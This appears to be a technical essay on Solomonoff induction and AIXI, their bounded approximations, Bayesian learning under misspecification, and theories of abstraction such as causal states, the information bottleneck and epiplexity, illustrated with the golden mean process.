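No computable predictor can satisfy Solomonoff's bound. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs it, finds which symbol it assigns the higher probability, and prints the other one. The predictor is then wrong about every symbol in a string whose program is only slightly longer than the predictor's. The ideal predictor makes finitely many mistakes on any computable string, so it can't be computable.

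AIXI is uncomputable as well, although its score is easier to approach. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can get as close to that score as anyone likes. Their proof uses a lookup table of AIXI's first *k* actions and ignores everything after that, when the discounted rewards hardly matter. As with Blockhead, the table exists, but the proof provides no way to fill it in.

An approximate predictor can have a much weaker guarantee than the ideal Bayesian mixture, which suggests that abstraction is more than a practical shortcut. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, considers a trained network whose average log loss is within η bits per episode of the ideal mixture's. In an environment of prior weight *w*, the bound on the network's total squared error grows with log₂(1/*w*) + η/*w*, while the ideal mixture's bound has only the first term. If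 η is 0.01 bits and *w* is one in a million, the first term is about 20 and the second is 10,000.

The second term is so large because the network can concentrate its errors on rare environments, where they hardly affect the average. Li and Teng had already proved that a universal mixture contains infinitely many environments for which an error of this order is possible. Suwandi extends the result to agents that choose their own actions. Such an agent multiplies the penalty if it visits situations that were rare in training, and planning tends to lead it there by favouring plans about which its model is too optimistic. Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the damage remains proportional to η, but the guarantee for an individual environment can fail.

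### A prior that forbids exploration

AIXI has a further problem that unlimited computation doesn't solve. For any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always pulling the left lever of a slot machine, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from it, the agent gets no reward for the rest of time, which they call hell. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the usual mixture by ε/2, for a small number ε.

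While the agent obeys, both parts of the new prior make the same predictions, so no observation can shift the odds between them. With ε = 0.1, the agent stays 91% sure that disobedience leads to hell. Since rewards never exceed 1, it expects at most 0.09 from disobeying, and it keeps pulling the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns less than guessing at random.

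The same prior hardly affects a predictor, because it multiplies the weight of every environment by at least 0.05 and so raises the bound on log loss by at most 4.3 bits. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions.

These priors also undermine AIXI's claim to be the most intelligent agent. The choice of universal machine sets the weights in the Legg–Hutter score. Leike and Hutter show that a suitable machine gives almost the top score to any computable policy, including doing nothing, and that another gives AIXI a score near zero. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for each one some environment rewards it and punishes its rivals. They conclude that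 AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This seems sensible, but a person's choice of sources then takes over part of the prior's role in the theory.

Forcing the agent to explore helps, but it is also dangerous. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent, Inq, that acts partly at random and eventually does as well as possible from wherever it finds itself. Catt also shows that any agent with such a guarantee will eventually be incapacitated, because it has to keep trying things to be sure of missing nothing, and some of them are traps. Another agent, Mentee, leaves the exploring to a human mentor. Leike and Hutter mention one case where Bayesian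 agents need no such help, in which every mistake is reversible and the agent looks further and further ahead.

### When every hypothesis is false

The expert version of the mixture bound still holds under misspecification, but it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as its best hypothesis, which may be poor. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, which is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with a hypothesis instead of the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved similar results for much richer classes of hypotheses.

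In the golden mean process each symbol depends on the last, so Berk's theorem doesn't apply. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, covers such cases. Suppose a learner considers every possible coin, each with its own fixed probability *q* of printing a 1. Since a third of the symbols are 1s, the average loss of a coin is

$$L(q)=-\tfrac13\log_2 q-\tfrac23\log_2(1-q)$$

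The slope of this curve is zero where 1/*q* = 2/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1/3, the biased coin of the earlier example. The posterior concentrates on this value, and the learner goes on losing 0.918 bits per symbol indefinitely, although 0.667 is possible. After a million symbols it has lost about 252,000 bits more than someone who knows the rule. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that more data will remove the effect of a bad prior but generally can't correct a misspecified model.

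This learner misjudges its own accuracy even when counting 1s over a year, where 1/3 is the right figure. After 10,000 symbols, its posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.47 percentage points, but the actual frequency of 1s varies by only 0.27 points from string to string, because the ban on consecutive 1s spaces them more evenly than a coin would. The learner is therefore too cautious here, though in other cases it is too confident. Jewson reviews several ways of correcting for this.

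A richer set of hypotheses doesn't always contain the truth either. Shalizi's own example, the "even process", has the same two hidden states as the golden mean process, with the same probabilities of moving between them, but prints its 1s in blocks of even length. The learner considers Markov chains with a memory of any finite length. None is exactly right, because the current block of 1s may have begun further back than the chain's memory reaches. Longer memories come closer, so under Shalizi's conditions the posterior keeps shifting to longer ones, and the probability of any fixed length goes to zero. A learner that tracked one bit, whether the current block's length so far was odd or even, could predict as well as possible.

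The posterior may also never settle. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives an example. In a simple case, an observer watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. Each head doubles the odds on 2/3, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, heads or tails typically leads by around 100, so the observer is almost certain of one false hypothesis, at odds of about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. Later the lead reverses, and the observer becomes just as certain of the other. An observer who ignored the data and kept the two hypotheses equally likely would correctly assign heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss.

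### Low log loss and poor predictions

The mixture bound limits log loss, but a learner may need to do well on a different measure. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) demonstrates the difference with a standard statistical task, fitting a straight-line relationship between a quantity and up to 50 possible causes, only four of which mattered. The Bayesian learner assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but about half of the data points lay exactly at zero with no noise, and the rest had twice the average variance.

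One of the learner's hypotheses had the right four causes and the lowest possible squared error, but the learner preferred more complicated ones that predicted much worse. When the noise really was uniform, it did very well. When the noise was not uniform, it eventually recovered, but only after a great deal of data, and it took even longer with 100 possible causes.

This happens because a blend of many complicated hypotheses can imitate uneven noise, which none of them can do alone. The blend had a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, so Bayesian updating was succeeding by its own standard, but the blend's average prediction had a higher squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen restored good predictions by raising each likelihood to a power below 1, which makes the learner respond less to each observation. Learners built for misspecification go further in this direction.

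Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to cause trouble, and that it is an open question how often such failures occur in real data. Their result is compatible with the theorems of Berk and his successors, because the example doesn't meet the conditions those theorems require. But it casts doubt on the claim that real learners are good to the extent that they approximate Bayesian updating, because the learner in the example did the updating exactly, and a deliberate departure from it improved the predictions.

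### An agent inside its world

AIXI is outside its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any real agent is part of the world it tries to model, and therefore smaller than that world. To model everything in full detail, the agent would have to contain a model of itself as big as the whole agent. An agent with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, while a world that contains the agent and a light switch has at least twice as many, so the agent can't have a different memory state for each state of the world.

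This argument is weaker against exact laws than against exact descriptions. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off, each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The rule fits in a sentence, yet some arrangements of cells can carry out any computation. An agent inside such a world could store the true rule and give it a high prior probability. It still couldn't store the state of the whole grid or, in general, compute future states before the grid reached them. This grain of truth would therefore do little to improve the agent's predictions.

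Prediction also becomes harder when the world responds to it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at each map and build the road somewhere else, so no map can be accurate. They argue that an agent inside its world faces several problems that are different in kind from the one AIXI solves, so a better approximation to AIXI wouldn't solve them. They expect the objection that every theory idealises, and their complaint is not that AIXI is impossible to run.

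The big world hypothesis is the idea, from research on machines that keep learning, that the world is always bigger than the agent. An agent that can never represent the best fixed solution should keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is currently in. Earlier researchers usually modelled this limit by capping the agent's memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive it from the agent being part of its environment. Their environment can carry out any computation and, like the Game of Life, follows the same local rule everywhere. The agent is a finite patch of this environment. They prove that, however large the patch, the agent faces a partly hidden environment with infinitely many states.

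They then propose a goal for the agent called interactivity, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. The agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and an agent that stops learning falls short of that limit. In their tests, deep linear networks gained interactivity as they grew, while the more usual non-linear networks struggled to sustain it. The theorem about size is more general than the conclusion about learning for ever, because that conclusion depends on a goal that rewards finding new things to learn. An agent with a narrower purpose could stop. For example, someone betting on the golden mean process has nothing more to learn once they know the rule.

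### Universal agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues, working in the AIXI tradition, answer part of this criticism. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Two such agents can each include the other in their hypotheses. This is impossible for two ordinary AIXIs, because AIXI considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable.

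This requires a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what a program will probably do, even when that program can consult the same oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. The reflective oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program prints each symbol half of the time and neither answer is wrong.

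The usual convergence theorems apply again because the agent's hypotheses now include the true one. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the agent cooperates because it treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's, whereas standard game theory recommends defection. Reflective oracles largely solve the problem of self-reference for ideal agents, but the problem of size remains because no physical computer can implement one exactly.

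*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that has no explicit model of its environment. Its hypotheses are programs that use the history so far to predict the total reward that will follow each available action over a fixed number of steps. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random a small, fixed share of the time. Kim and Lee prove that, given suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible reward. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this for every small margin.

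AIQI has to predict only its own rewards correctly, which weakens the link between universal intelligence and a complete model of the world. In that respect it resembles an abstraction built for a purpose. But the proof still needs a grain of truth, meaning that one of AIQI's hypotheses must predict those rewards exactly, and the rewards depend on AIQI's own future behaviour. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to meet this condition. The guarantee also compares AIQI with the best that any agent could do from AIQI's current position, so AIQI would still satisfy it after a random action had led it into a trap where it could no longer earn any reward.

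## Perfect-model agents cut down to limited computation

If real intelligence is the ideal with less computing power, then limiting AIXI's computation should turn it into something like a real mind. Hutter outlined a limited version in 2000, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, and described it fully in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He named it AIXItl because it considers only programs that take at most *t* steps per cycle and are at most *l* bits long.

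### AIXItl

In every cycle, each program that AIXItl considers outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward it will go on to earn. Before the first cycle, AIXItl generates every string of a certain length and checks whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are short enough. In each cycle, it runs each of them for *t* steps and takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a useless program could control every action by outputting a huge estimate.

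Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as the estimate of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. But each cycle takes about 2^*l* × *t* steps. If *l* is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, there are 10³⁰ programs to run. At a microsecond each, a single cycle would last about three million times the age of the universe. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

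Hutter's earlier design limited the programs in AIXI's mixture but kept its exhaustive planning, and it was no better. In chess, it was only guaranteed to beat players who search every continuation by brute force, and such players are very poor when limited to a reasonable amount of time. AIXItl avoids this weakness, but it ignores any program that chooses good actions without being able to justify them, which might include a strong chess player who moves by intuition.

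Hutter concedes that this blind search is inferior to human thinking, though "only" in the time it takes. This is a large concession for a theory of real minds, because a person chooses a chess move in seconds and so must be using some other method, and nothing in AIXItl indicates what that method is.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) proposed starting from the machine instead, to find a standard of rationality that a real system could meet. Always taking the best action is impossible, because working out the best action takes time. A program that eventually finds the right answer isn't much use either. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent also can't choose the ideal amount of thought for each decision, since that choice may be harder than the decision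 itself.

Their solution is to compare whole programs. Let 𝓛 be the set of programs that a machine *M* can run. The bounded-optimal program is the one that does best on average over the environments *q* that the machine may face, each with probability *p*(*q*):

$$\ell^{*}=\arg\max_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\sum_{q}p(q)\,V(\ell,M,q)$$

*V* is the value the machine achieves in *q* when it runs the program ℓ. A program that computes for too long gets a low score because the world changes in the meantime.

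Russell and Subramanian apply the idea to a mail-sorting machine. In a simplified case, a letter arrives every second and there are two programs for reading addresses. One takes half a second and gets 80% right, while the other takes a second and a half and gets 96% right. The quick program is better because the slow one never finishes in time. On a machine twice as fast, the slow program needs only 0.75 seconds and becomes the better choice.

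One objection to bounded optimality is that a theory of intelligence shouldn't give a different answer for every faster computer. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard for a given machine if, when run on a copy of the machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does as well in sufficiently complex environments as the best program does on the original.

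Some programs meet this standard whatever the deadlines are. One way to build such a program is to have it run a version designed for a one-second deadline, then versions for two seconds, four seconds and so on, always keeping the latest answer. Whenever the interruption comes, the last version to finish had at least a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times as fast is enough to meet the standard. Allowing for a faster machine makes the definition less sensitive to hardware, but a factor of four can matter a great deal to a real agent, such as a pedestrian who has to notice a car in time to avoid it.

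Bounded optimality also allows the best program to look nothing like the ideal agent. Russell and Subramanian suspected, without proof, that programs designed to be right eventually are a poor starting point for finding the best limited program. They cite Neyman's 1985 theorem about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the number of rounds is fixed and known, unlimited agents in equilibrium defect throughout, but agents with a limited number of memory states have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate and both earn more. In the simplest case, an agent with fewer states than there are rounds can't count to the last round, so it can't wait until then to defect.

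Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removed the separate machine altogether by having the environment itself compute the agent. The designers choose only an initial program of limited length. The environment then determines how much computation the agent gets, and may alter or destroy it. One example is a square of cells in the Game of Life containing a pattern that serves as its "heart". Moving patterns from outside may hit the square, and the best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. Which square is best depends on the laws of the world, which is more reasonable than depending on a particular computer. But the definition doesn't show how to find the best square or tell what sort of model it would contain.

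### Solomonoff induction over short, fast programs

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies how neural networks learn, has tried to use a limited form of Solomonoff induction to explain why they often predict well even on data unlike their training data. For example, a network trained to recognise animals in outdoor photographs might then have to recognise them indoors. Bushnaq sketched the argument in February 2025, in *Proof idea*, and derived much of it that September, in *From SLT to AIT*.

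The learner in his derivation sees a series of inputs and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. The inputs could be chess positions, and the label could be whether White can force a win. Bushnaq assumes that some program generates the labels, possibly with some randomness, but assumes nothing about where the inputs come from.

The hypotheses are all programs exactly *T* bits long, each with the same prior probability. This still favours simple programs, because a shorter program leaves more of the *T* bits unused, and each setting of the unused bits counts as a separate hypothesis. If *T* is 100, a 30-bit program has 2⁷⁰ versions and a 40-bit program has 2⁶⁰, so the shorter one gets 1,024 times as much weight. Solomonoff induction gives them the same relative weights, and the mixture bound applies as before.

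Bushnaq then stops any program that exceeds a fixed amount of time or memory. The true program may now be missing from the hypotheses, but the learner can still compete with any program *q* that remains. If the shortest version of *q* has *C*(*q*) bits, then after *n* labels

$$\text{expected total log loss}\;\le\;C(q)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(H_i+D_i(q)\bigr)$$

Here *H*ᵢ is the unavoidable loss on label *i* due to real randomness, and *D*ᵢ(*q*) is the average extra loss from predicting with *q* instead of the true probabilities.

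In the chess example *H*ᵢ is zero, since the rules settle whether White can force a win. A short program could work out every label by searching all continuations, but it would run far beyond any realistic time limit. By Solomonoff's bound, an unlimited learner would lose perhaps a few thousand bits in total at most. A limited learner has to rely on programs that count pieces and check whether the king is safe. If the best of these loses 0.2 bits per position, its total loss reaches 2,000 bits after 10,000 positions and 200,000 bits after a million. The limited learner's guarantee therefore doesn't imply that its predictions converge on the truth.

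The bound is useful only if some program within the limits predicts the data well. *Proof idea* calls such data "efficiently predictable". Bushnaq notes that people predict many things with a practical amount of computation, but says he doesn't know why. He suggests the reason may be related to why so much of the world "seems to abstract well". The limited ideal therefore assumes a fact that a theory of abstraction would try to explain.

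The limits also apply only to the hypotheses, and the learner must still run 2^*T* programs for every prediction. For example, a program that contains a cipher's secret key can decode messages quickly, so a learner with a large enough *T* could break the cipher, in effect by trying every key. The learner is no closer to a real mind than AIXItl is, but it depends less on the choice of machine than bounded optimality does. As with ordinary Solomonoff induction, switching computers adds only a fixed number of bits, provided the new one has enough extra time and memory.

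### From programs to network weights

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To apply the argument to networks, Bushnaq replaces the programs with settings of the weights, all equally likely at the start within some bounded region. Any exact setting has probability zero, so he takes one good setting *w* and groups it with every setting whose predictions match its own to within ε bits on every possible input. If this group makes up a fraction 2^(−*C*) of the region, then *C* replaces program length, and the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of *w* by at most *C* + *n*ε bits.

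Suppose ten weights must be right to within a thousandth of their range and a million others make no difference. Then *C* is about 100 bits, all of it from the ten weights. With a tolerance of 0.001 bits per example and 10,000 examples, the learner's total loss is at most 110 bits more than that of *w*. If halving the tolerance means setting each of the ten weights twice as precisely, it adds 10 bits to *C* but takes only 5 bits off the loss the tolerance allows. With 100,000 examples it would take off 50 bits, so more data justifies a more exact description.

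Bushnaq started from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. That theory requires a match only on average over data like the training data. Requiring a match on every input makes the bound hold when the data change, but it also makes *C* larger, and nobody yet knows by how much in practice.

This bound alone doesn't show that learning with networks is a form of Solomonoff induction, which also requires every short program to correspond to a large share of the possible weights. Bushnaq thinks this is false for many kinds of network. He had expected it to hold for transformers, the networks behind most language models, when they write out intermediate steps, because they can then imitate any program within the limits. However, he couldn't prove it. Unused bits at the end of a program can take any value, but an unused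 neuron is harmless only while its weights stay within a certain range. Unused neurons therefore reduce the share of weights that correspond to a short program, so short programs lose some of their advantage.

A comment on the February sketch raises the related objection that any prior that gives the truth some weight leads to a bound of this type, so program length matters only if some property of the network introduces it.

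*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a connection between the total weight of a network and the length of the shortest program for the same function. The theorem applies to transformers that repeat the same layer and store each weight with fixed precision. If the shortest program has *K* bits, the smallest total weight of a network that computes the function is close to *K*/log₂*K* for large *K*, counted in units of the smallest non-zero weight. For a million-bit program, this is about 50,000 units. Engineers usually penalise large weights during training, so the theorem may help explain why trained networks tend to compute simple functions. But it describes the network with the smallest total weight, which training may not find, and it places no limit on running time. A second result, about random weights, is partly negative. As networks with random weights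 grow without limit, either almost none of them have a small total weight, or almost none ever produce any output.

### Gradient descent and the hidden XOR

In practice, engineers train networks by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Bushnaq calls this a "bargain bin" approximation of Bayesian learning. He argues that small steps tend to lead to simple functions because simple functions take up much more of the space of weights than complex ones.

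The main objection is that gradient descent can only move to nearby settings, whereas a Bayesian learner weighs them all at once. In the discussion published as *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Kaarel Hänni illustrates this with a hidden XOR. The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose each input consists of 100 random bits, and the label is the XOR of 50 of them, which the learner has to identify. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, so a Bayesian learner that gives them equal prior weight has a total log loss of at most 100 bits. After about 110 examples, usually only the right subset still fits the data. Finding it takes little computation, because each example gives a linear equation, and a computer can solve them all in roughly a million simple steps.

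Gradient descent struggles because partial progress does not improve accuracy. A guess that includes 49 of the right 50 bits gives the correct label half the time, the same as a guess that includes none of them.

In the same discussion, Dmitry Vaintrob concludes more generally that training can find only solutions it can reach from a random start through a series of small improvements, and that the solution a Bayesian learner would prefer is often not one of them. A network that had already learned some logic could solve the XOR problem, but by a longer route and with a less efficient result. He suspects this is why trained networks' solutions are often more modular than the most efficient ones.

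Bushnaq accepts that gradient descent can't do everything Bayesian learning can, and *Proof idea* gives this same problem as an example. He replies that a learner can take small steps from moment to moment and still end up far from where it started. For example, someone who wants to build a car might first design one in an imaginary world where wheels turn without engines, then return to the real problem and start from that design. The rules for choosing what to work on next can be crude at first and improve through the same kind of learning, until they include something like formal logic.

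This is a plausible description of how people invent things, but the error bound doesn't cover it. The bound depends on how much of the space of weights a good solution occupies. In Bushnaq's reply, a learner's discoveries also depend on the order in which it tackles problems, so two learners with the same prior and data could arrive at different concepts.

Hänni also doubts that Bayesian learning with networks would generalise well. By his rough calculations, some infinitely wide networks would do little more than fit a kind of polynomial, because they never form useful intermediate quantities. He says he may be wrong about this case, but if he is right, ordinary networks may succeed partly because their training isn't Bayesian.

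The most recent defence of the ideal, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), gives a Solomonoff learner access to everything that a real learner already knows. It proves that another predictor can do substantially better than this Solomonoff learner only if the predictor's code contains extra information about the data. But it accepts that a limited learner can't settle on a universal prior at the start and has to build up its preferences as it goes. It leaves open whether networks favour all short programs and how practical training affects any such preference.

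Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, is more sceptical and recommends studying the assumptions built into each network. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that more computation on a fixed prediction task doesn't turn a network into a mixture over programs. Even when networks are trained to imitate Solomonoff induction, much of their success comes from training data that other programs generated.

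If mathematicians filled all of these gaps, a trained chess network would provably predict almost as well as the best program of a certain length and speed. The guarantee would be the same whether that program checked the king's safety, stored a table of pawn formations or used some feature that no player has named. King safety doesn't appear in the rules that determine who can force a win, and it matters only to players who can't search to the end of the game. The limited ideal would favour a program that used king safety if the program was short, fast and predicted well. But it wouldn't explain why king safety makes such a program possible when most other summaries of the board don't, or determine whether a player who needs only a draw should pay attention to the same features.

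## Abstractions judged by how well they predict

King safety in chess and the last symbol of the golden mean string are both summaries, and a theory of abstraction has to explain what makes them good. One answer is that a good summary helps its user predict a lot and takes few resources to keep. Several theories make this idea precise, but they differ on which resources to count.

### Causal states

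In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed grouping pasts by the futures that follow them. Two pasts *x* and *x*′ belong to the same causal state if every possible future, of any length, is equally likely after both:

$$x\sim x'\iff P(\text{future}\mid x)=P(\text{future}\mid x')$$

An observer who knows the current causal state can forget everything else about the past. "Causal" here means only that one kind of event regularly follows another.

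The golden mean process has two causal states, one for pasts that end in 0 and one for pasts that end in 1. It spends 2/3 of its time in the first and 1/3 in the second. The memory an observer needs is the average uncertainty about the current state:

$$C=\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac32+\tfrac13\log_2 3=0.918\text{ bits}$$

This is less than one bit because the states are not equally common. Someone tracking a thousand such machines could store all their current states in about 918 bits. Knowing the state reduces log loss by 0.252 bits per symbol compared with predicting from the biased coin. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove in *Computational Mechanics* that this reduction per symbol can never exceed the memory needed to store the state.

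The main theorems about causal states show that no summary of the past predicts better than they do, and that any summary that predicts equally well takes at least as much memory. A summary that predicts equally well with the same amount of memory groups pasts in the same way, except perhaps those with zero probability. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* therefore calls any other optimal predictor "a disguised version of the causal states".

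The proof uses the fact that an average of different distributions is more uncertain than those distributions are on average. An observer whose summary lumps together pasts with different futures has to predict with such an average, so the predictions are worse. A summary that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore only split them further, which takes more memory. For example, an observer of the golden mean process who remembers the last two symbols sees 00, 01 and 10 equally often. Remembering which pair occurred takes 1.585 bits, but the predictions are no better than with the causal states.

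*An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* adds that an observer can make the best possible predictions from causal states under any reasonable measure of loss, not just log loss. But the states are the smallest summary only for someone who wants to predict futures of every length. Suppose each symbol in a binary string is usually a copy of the symbol two places back. The causal states record the last two symbols, which takes 2 bits. Someone who will make just one prediction, about the next symbol, needs only the second-to-last symbol, which takes 1 bit.

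The theorems also assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every string and that these probabilities never change. The theory therefore describes the best summary of a process the observer already understands completely, and in this respect it resembles the Bayesian ideal it might replace.

It also leaves out the work of finding the current state. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If its internal state has 128 bits, a long enough stretch of past output normally determines that state, and so all future output. In theory an observer can then predict every symbol with at most 128 bits of memory. But a computer that tried a billion billion states per second would need hundreds of times the age of the universe to find the right one, and for a good generator nobody knows a much faster way.

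### The information bottleneck

Causal states preserve every distinction that helps with prediction, however little it helps. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek published in 2000, gives up some predictive accuracy to get a smaller summary.

Let *X* be the thing to summarise, *T* the summary and *Y* whatever the user wants to know about. The mutual information *I*(*T*;*Y*) is the number of bits by which knowing *T* reduces the average surprise at *Y*. Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2022), in *A Linear Programming Approach for Resource-Aware Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions*, write the problem as minimising *I*(*T*;*X*), the information kept, while holding *I*(*T*;*Y*) above some minimum. The same trade-off can take the form of a price:

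$$\min_{p(t\mid x)}\; I(T;X)-\beta\, I(T;Y)$$

Here β is the number of bits of memory the user would be willing to use to reduce surprise by one bit. The minimum is over all rules *p*(*t*|*x*) for turning *X* into *T*, including partly random ones.

For the golden mean process, let *X* be the past and *Y* the future. The best rule always records a 0 as a 0, but records a 1 as a 1 only with some probability *q*, and otherwise as a 0. Let *h*(*p*) be the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability *p*. Then the memory is *h*(*q*/3) − *h*(*q*)/3 and the saving is *h*(1/3) − (1 − *q*/3) *h*(1/(3 − *q*)).

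| Share of 1s recorded | Memory (bits) | Surprise saved per symbol (bits) | Price β at which this is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 2.71 or less |
| 25% | 0.143 | 0.051 | 2.87 |
| 50% | 0.317 | 0.109 | 3.15 |
| 75% | 0.541 | 0.175 | 3.74 |
| 100% | 0.918 | 0.252 | unlimited |

The rule never records a false 1 because a recorded 1 is useful only while it guarantees that the next symbol is 0. Going from 75% to 100% accuracy takes 0.377 bits of memory and saves only 0.077 bits of surprise, while the first 25% takes 0.143 bits and saves 0.051. If saving a bit of surprise is worth less than 2.71 bits of memory, the best policy is to remember nothing.

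*Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) shows that, for processes in general, the best summary becomes the set of causal states as β grows without limit. At lower values of β, the best summaries are coarser groupings, which *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) calls "lossy causal states".

These groupings matter most when the exact model is enormous. *Structure or Noise?* (2007) examines a source of 0s and 1s with infinitely many causal states. When it uses the past five symbols to predict the next two, it finds six effective states. Reducing these to about three hardly affects the predictions, but reducing them further makes the predictions much worse. An observer that can store only three states therefore still has a definite best model.

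The bottleneck thus determines what to drop when memory runs short, but someone has to choose *Y* and supply the exact joint probabilities of *X* and *Y*. Larsson and colleagues use the method to draw maps for robots, with fine detail in some places and large blocks in others. *Y* might be whether each small square contains an obstacle. A robot plans a route faster on a map with fewer squares, but the bottleneck objective measures only the information in the map, not planning time.

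Choosing the whole future as *Y* also implies a purpose, because it weights every bit of surprise equally. A gambler who has bet a fortune on one rare symbol would want a different summary. Such cases motivate theories that select summaries by reward.

### Models limited to what the agent does

An agent that acts can sometimes get by with a smaller model because it never does most of the things it could do. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three things that a world model might predict:

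- what the environment will do in response to any sequence of actions;
- what the agent will do in response to any sequence of observations;
- what the two will actually do together.

Each kind of model has its own causal states, and in general there is no simple way to get the third set from the other two.

Their main example is an environment with one hidden bit. The action "reset" sets the bit by a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action the agent sees a reading of the bit, which we can suppose is wrong 10% of the time.

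If the agent resets and reads a 1, the odds that the hidden bit is 1 are 9 to 1. While the agent holds, each further reading of 1 multiplies the odds by 9 and each 0 divides them by 9. After one, two and three 1s in a row, the chance that the next reading is also a 1 is 82%, 89.0% and 89.9%. With more 1s, this chance approaches 90% without reaching it. Since each of these pasts gives a different prediction, a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many causal states.

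Now suppose the agent has a fixed habit. It resets, holds once, holds a second time only if the reading from the first hold was 1, and then resets again. The agent's own behaviour has three causal states, and the joint system has five:

- the agent is about to reset;
- it is about to hold for the first time, and the hidden bit is 1 with probability 90%;
- the same, but with probability 10%;
- it is about to hold for the second time, and the hidden bit is 1 with probability 98.8%;
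- the same, but with probability 50%.

A model of the environment that covers only the actions the agent takes needs these five states and a sixth for "this never happens". Baltieri and colleagues prove that such a restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model, and that the joint model completely determines it.

The contrast between infinitely many states and six is a little misleading. After three 1s in a row, all further 1s together change the prediction by about a tenth of a percentage point, so an information bottleneck would merge nearly all of the states with almost no loss of predictive accuracy. Restricting the model loses no accuracy as long as the agent sticks to its habit.

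The restricted model makes no prediction about what happens if the agent holds a third time, so it suits an agent with settled habits better than one planning to change them. AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions, so it would need the unrestricted model. The best model of an unchanging environment can therefore depend on the agent's behaviour as well as its memory.

### Epiplexity

None of these measures would notice if the computation took a million years. In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed one that would. They start from the two-part code, a standard way to describe data by first writing down a model and then using it to encode the data. The total length is the length of the model plus the log loss. They allow only programs that run within *T* steps, and look for the one that gives the shortest total:

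$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\bigl\{\,|P|+\mathbb E[-\log_2 P(X)]\,\bigr\}$$

𝒫_*T* contains the programs that can generate samples and calculate probabilities within the time limit, and |*P*| is a program's length in bits. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data *X*, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can use. The best program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data look to that observer.

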